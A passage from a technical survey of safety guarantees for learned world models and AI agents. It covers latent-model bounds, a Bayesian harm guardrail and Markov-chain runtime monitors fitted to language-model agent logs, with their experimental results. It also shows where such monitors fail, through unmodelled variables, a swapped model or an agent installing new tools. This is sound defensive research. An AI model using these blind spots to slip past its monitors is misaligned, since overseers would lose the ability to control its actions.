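Errors can also come from how the network groups states. Suppose it gives two states the same internal code because the old policy did equally well in both. A new action earns 2 in the common state but loses 200 in the other, which occurs 1% of the time. The agent can't tell the two states apart, so it takes the action in both and earns 0.99 · 2 − 0.01 · 200 = −0.02 on average.

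Delgrange and colleagues respond by limiting how much the policy can change between rounds of data collection. Each update may multiply an action's probability by any factor between 2 − C and C, where C is between 1 and 2. With C = 1.5, an action with probability 0.001 can rise to at most 0.0015 before the agent collects new data. They proved that if the model is finite and each policy is evaluated exactly, the policy never gets worse and converges to the best one. They also bound the additional error from using a learned model. On 57 Atari games, their algorithm matched or beat strong standard methods. Like the safe policy improvement described earlier, the guarantee is relative to the previous policy and gives no absolute limit λ.

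*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) argues that predictive accuracy alone can't establish safety, because errors can also arise in the agent's memory, its evaluation of plans or its execution of actions.

### Discrete latent models

Compressing the world into finitely many codes can produce a model that a program can check. In *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023) start with a policy that an agent has already learned. They train an encoder that turns each state into a string of bits, a small "latent" MDP over these strings, and a simplified policy that uses only the bits. Labels such as "unsafe" are copied directly into reserved bits, so the encoder can't mislabel an unsafe state.

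The latent model must predict the label bits jointly. If the next state is either the goal or a crash, each with probability 0.5, a model that predicts the two bits independently assigns probability 0.25 to a state that is both. An earlier version of the method had this flaw.

The guarantee uses two average errors, measured while the simplified policy runs in the real environment. L_R is the average error in the predicted reward, and L_P is the average distance between the true and predicted distributions of the next code. This is the Wasserstein distance, which equals the total variation distance if all different codes are one unit apart. The average difference between the real and latent values is then at most

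(L_R + γ · L_P) / (1 − γ)

This bound resembles the simulation lemma but uses an average error instead of the largest one. A value can be a discounted probability of failure, where a failure after k steps is weighted by γᵏ. The bound requires an ergodic environment, meaning that the agent keeps returning to the same set of states, as it does when every run ends with a restart.

Delgrange and colleagues tested the method on five standard control problems. The table shows their upper estimates of L_P and the failure probabilities they computed in the latent models. The bounds follow from the formula with γ = 0.99.

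| Problem | Latent states | L_P | Bound on the average difference | Latent failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.400 | 40 | 0.032 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.382 | 39 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.649 | 68 | 0.002 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.131 | 15 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.540 | 56 | 0.035 |

Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, and all of these bounds are larger than that, so they don't constrain the real failure probability. Bounding a failure probability doesn't require the reward term, but dropping it only lowers the best bound from 15 to 13. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the latent models are accurate, though they may be.

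*Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021) gives an algorithm that estimates L_P with PAC confidence. A simple way to get such an estimate is to record transitions and average 1 − P̄(next code), where P̄(next code) is the probability the latent model gave to the code that came next. Apart from sampling error, this average is never below the total variation distance. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 15,000 independent transitions limit the sampling error to 0.01 at 95% confidence. But ordinary randomness also raises the average, even when the model is exact. If a fair coin toss decides between two next codes and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, the average is 0.5 although the distance is 0.

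A useful bound, such as an average difference of at most 0.01 at γ = 0.99, requires L_P to be at most about 0.0001, which is 1,300 times smaller than the smallest loss in the table. Confirming a loss that small with Hoeffding's inequality would take about 150 million transitions. The bound also covers only the average error over all the states the policy visits. If a run lasts 200 steps, the starting state accounts for one visit in 200, so the error there could be 200 times the average. Lowering γ tightens the bound but gives late failures less weight. Even at γ = 0.99, a crash after 200 steps counts as only 0.13 of an immediate crash.

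The method is therefore most promising for short tasks with nearly predictable transitions. In *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024), Delgrange, Avni and colleagues divide a long task into short ones. They split a grid world with moving obstacles into rooms and train a latent policy for leaving each room safely through each door. A planner then uses the success probabilities from the latent models to choose the doors. The combined controller succeeded with high probability, and its observed success rates were close to the predicted ones. A standard learning algorithm never found a policy that reached the target. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another extension, which handles several objectives at once.

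### The world model in guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a research programme for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. The programme has three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, a specification of what is unacceptable, and a verifier that computes how far the system meets the specification. The paper ranks world models by level. Level 0 is no world model, and level 1 is a trained black-box simulator. Higher levels include probabilistic programs, whose assumptions people can read.

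The verifier's result is only as reliable as the world model, so the calculation must account for uncertainty in the model. One option is to make the world model a probability distribution over hypotheses. As with the Bayesian posteriors described earlier, the average risk over these hypotheses can be far below the risk under the true one, so anyone giving a guarantee about the true risk must state which hypotheses it covers.

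### A bound on harm from many theories

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) derive such a guarantee. They start with a finite or countable list of theories, each of which predicts both the data and the probability that an action causes harm. Bayes' rule gives each theory a posterior probability. A guardrail then blocks an action if a cautious but still plausible theory predicts too high a probability of harm.

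If the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the true theory eventually has the highest posterior probability. From some point on, the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm gives an upper bound on the true harm probability. But the theorem doesn't identify that point, so an engineer can't tell whether the bound already holds.

Their other main result doesn't require the data to be independent, which matters because an agent's actions affect its later data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior probability. The proof resembles the gambler's argument for confidence sequences. The inverse of this posterior probability doesn't grow on average, so it is unlikely ever to become very large.

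The guardrail sorts the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one that has at least a share α of the total for itself and all theories above it. Suppose α is 0.02 and there are five theories:

| Posterior probability | Share of the total so far | Kept? | Predicted harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | Yes | 0.001 |
| 0.06 | 0.0625 | Yes | 0.01 |
| 0.03 | 0.030 | Yes | 0.2 |
| 0.009 | 0.009 | No | 0.6 |
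| 0.001 | 0.001 | No | 1 |

The guardrail's bound is the highest harm among the theories it keeps, 0.2, whereas the average over all five theories is 0.014. If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, the bound holds for every action at every time with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, α = 0.02 is small enough only if the true theory's prior probability is above 0.4. With 1,000 equally likely theories, α must be below 0.00005, so the guardrail may keep many implausible theories.

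Bengio and colleagues tested this on a game with ten actions. Each action has a random reward whose average depends on ten hidden bits, which have 1,024 possible combinations. A reward above a threshold causes an explosion and ends the game. With α near 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it blocked few actions, and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values of α performed about as well as averaging over the theories.

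Large values of α also looked safer than they were. The guardrail overestimated the harm of most actions, but it usually underestimated the harm of those that actually had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. As with shields, limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk. Even if the guardrail uses the true theory, the probability of an explosion is 0.93 after 25 actions that each have a harm probability of 0.1.

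The guarantee assumes that the true theory is among the candidate theories. If it isn't, then with independent data the posterior concentrates on the theories that predict the data best, and these may be wrong about harm. The guarantee also assumes exact posterior probabilities. With a neural approximation, an agent might find actions whose harm the approximation underestimates, just as a planner can exploit errors in a world model. Bengio and colleagues list this risk among the open problems.

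### Markov chains from the logs of AI agents

An AI agent built on a language model works through a task in steps, such as running a command and reading the result. Several groups have fitted Markov models to logs of these steps. The transition probabilities depend on both the agent and its surroundings, so a different language model or prompt can change them.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) defines states by the answers to yes-or-no questions. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. The program counts transitions in recorded runs and adds one to the count of every transition that an expert considers possible. During operation, it looks up the probability of staying safe from the current state and intervenes if this falls below a threshold. The paper was first titled *Pro2Guard*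 (2025).

In tests on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, the program either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt.

| Intervention | θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

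In a driving simulator, the program gave a warning before every violation. With θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe runs, but it warned only 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead, depending on the scenario. The longest warning time, 38.66 seconds, required θ = 0.7, where the false-alarm rate was 100%.

Wang and colleagues also prove a PAC guarantee for the learned chain, but their experiments don't meet its conditions. For an error of 0.1 at 95% confidence, they would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs per household task, and they used 30. A weaker guarantee for driving, which covers only the property being monitored, needs 185 to 1,016 runs. By Hoeffding's inequality, 185 runs are also enough to estimate the share of unsafe runs by simple counting, without a Markov chain, but the chain also provides a prediction in the middle of a run.

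*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) learns an MDP while the agent works and repeatedly checks it with Storm. The demonstration uses an agent that repairs software bugs, with states that the developer defines by hand. The program can compute the highest achievable probability of a successful repair, but the language model may not make the choices needed to achieve it. The program uses observed frequencies without confidence intervals, so its results are estimates. The paper gives no detection rates. A later system, *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026), builds the states automatically from the logs.

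*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) adds tests of whether a Markov chain fits. One compares the predicted and observed times to success, and another checks whether a chain with two-step memory would fit better. On 15 artificial data sets with two-step memory, the memory test rejected all of the one-step chains and the timing test rejected none. The method also reports credible intervals. On new traces from seven simulated agent systems, the predicted probability of success within any given number of steps was off by at most 0.053. These traces came from known chains, so the result doesn't show that real agents behave like Markov chains.

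*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) gives some evidence that agent logs have a stable structure. On one benchmark, a single finite-state machine accounted for the traces of four language models, which suggests that the tools and tasks shape the possible sequences more than the language model does. But two agents can follow the same sequences with very different probabilities.

### Missing variables and changed environments

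All these guarantees rely on confidence sets that cover sampling error in the probabilities of a given model, but not the possibility that the model omits something important. More data can't remove this weakness. Wang and colleagues state that their PAC guarantee doesn't cover an inadequate choice of states.

Suppose an agent sometimes retries a failed command. The first retry is harmless, but a second one deletes data with probability 0.2. If half of all recorded retries are second ones, a chain with a single "retry" state assigns each retry a risk of 0.1. More logs only narrow the interval around 0.1, so a monitor that intervenes at a risk of 0.15 won't stop the second retry. If the developer switches to a new language model, transition probabilities estimated from the old logs may no longer apply.

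One response is to make the uncertainty set larger than the data require. An interval from 0 to 0.2 for the retry covers both cases. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) takes this approach to unknown correlations. Suppose private data leak only if two detectors both fail, and each fails with probability 0.01. The risk is 0.0001 if the failures are independent, but 0.01 if both detectors fail on the same inputs. The paper's method computes an upper bound on the risk that holds for any correlation. It still requires correct failure probabilities for the individual detectors, just as the engineer needs a reason to believe that 0.2 is high enough for the retry.

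Another reply is to check the model during operation and stop relying on the guarantee when the model fails. Dalrymple and colleagues want the relevant parts of a world model to be open to audit or monitoring at run time. The memory test would detect the retry problem, because the log shows whether the previous step was also a retry. But an unrecorded condition that varies independently from run to run may leave no pattern in the log, as with the wet roads earlier. Rare failures are also hard to monitor directly. If the crash probability per step rises from 0.001 to 0.01, a monitor that only counts crashes has no evidence of the change until the first crash, which takes 100 steps on average.

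The engineer can also restrict the system to conditions the model covers. A warehouse robot can stay on mapped floors, and a software agent can use a fixed language model, a short list of tools and a copy of the data that it can't permanently damage. This leaves fewer ways for the model to be wrong, but the guarantee depends on enforcing the restrictions. If the agent can install a new tool, for example, the logs no longer cover everything it can do.
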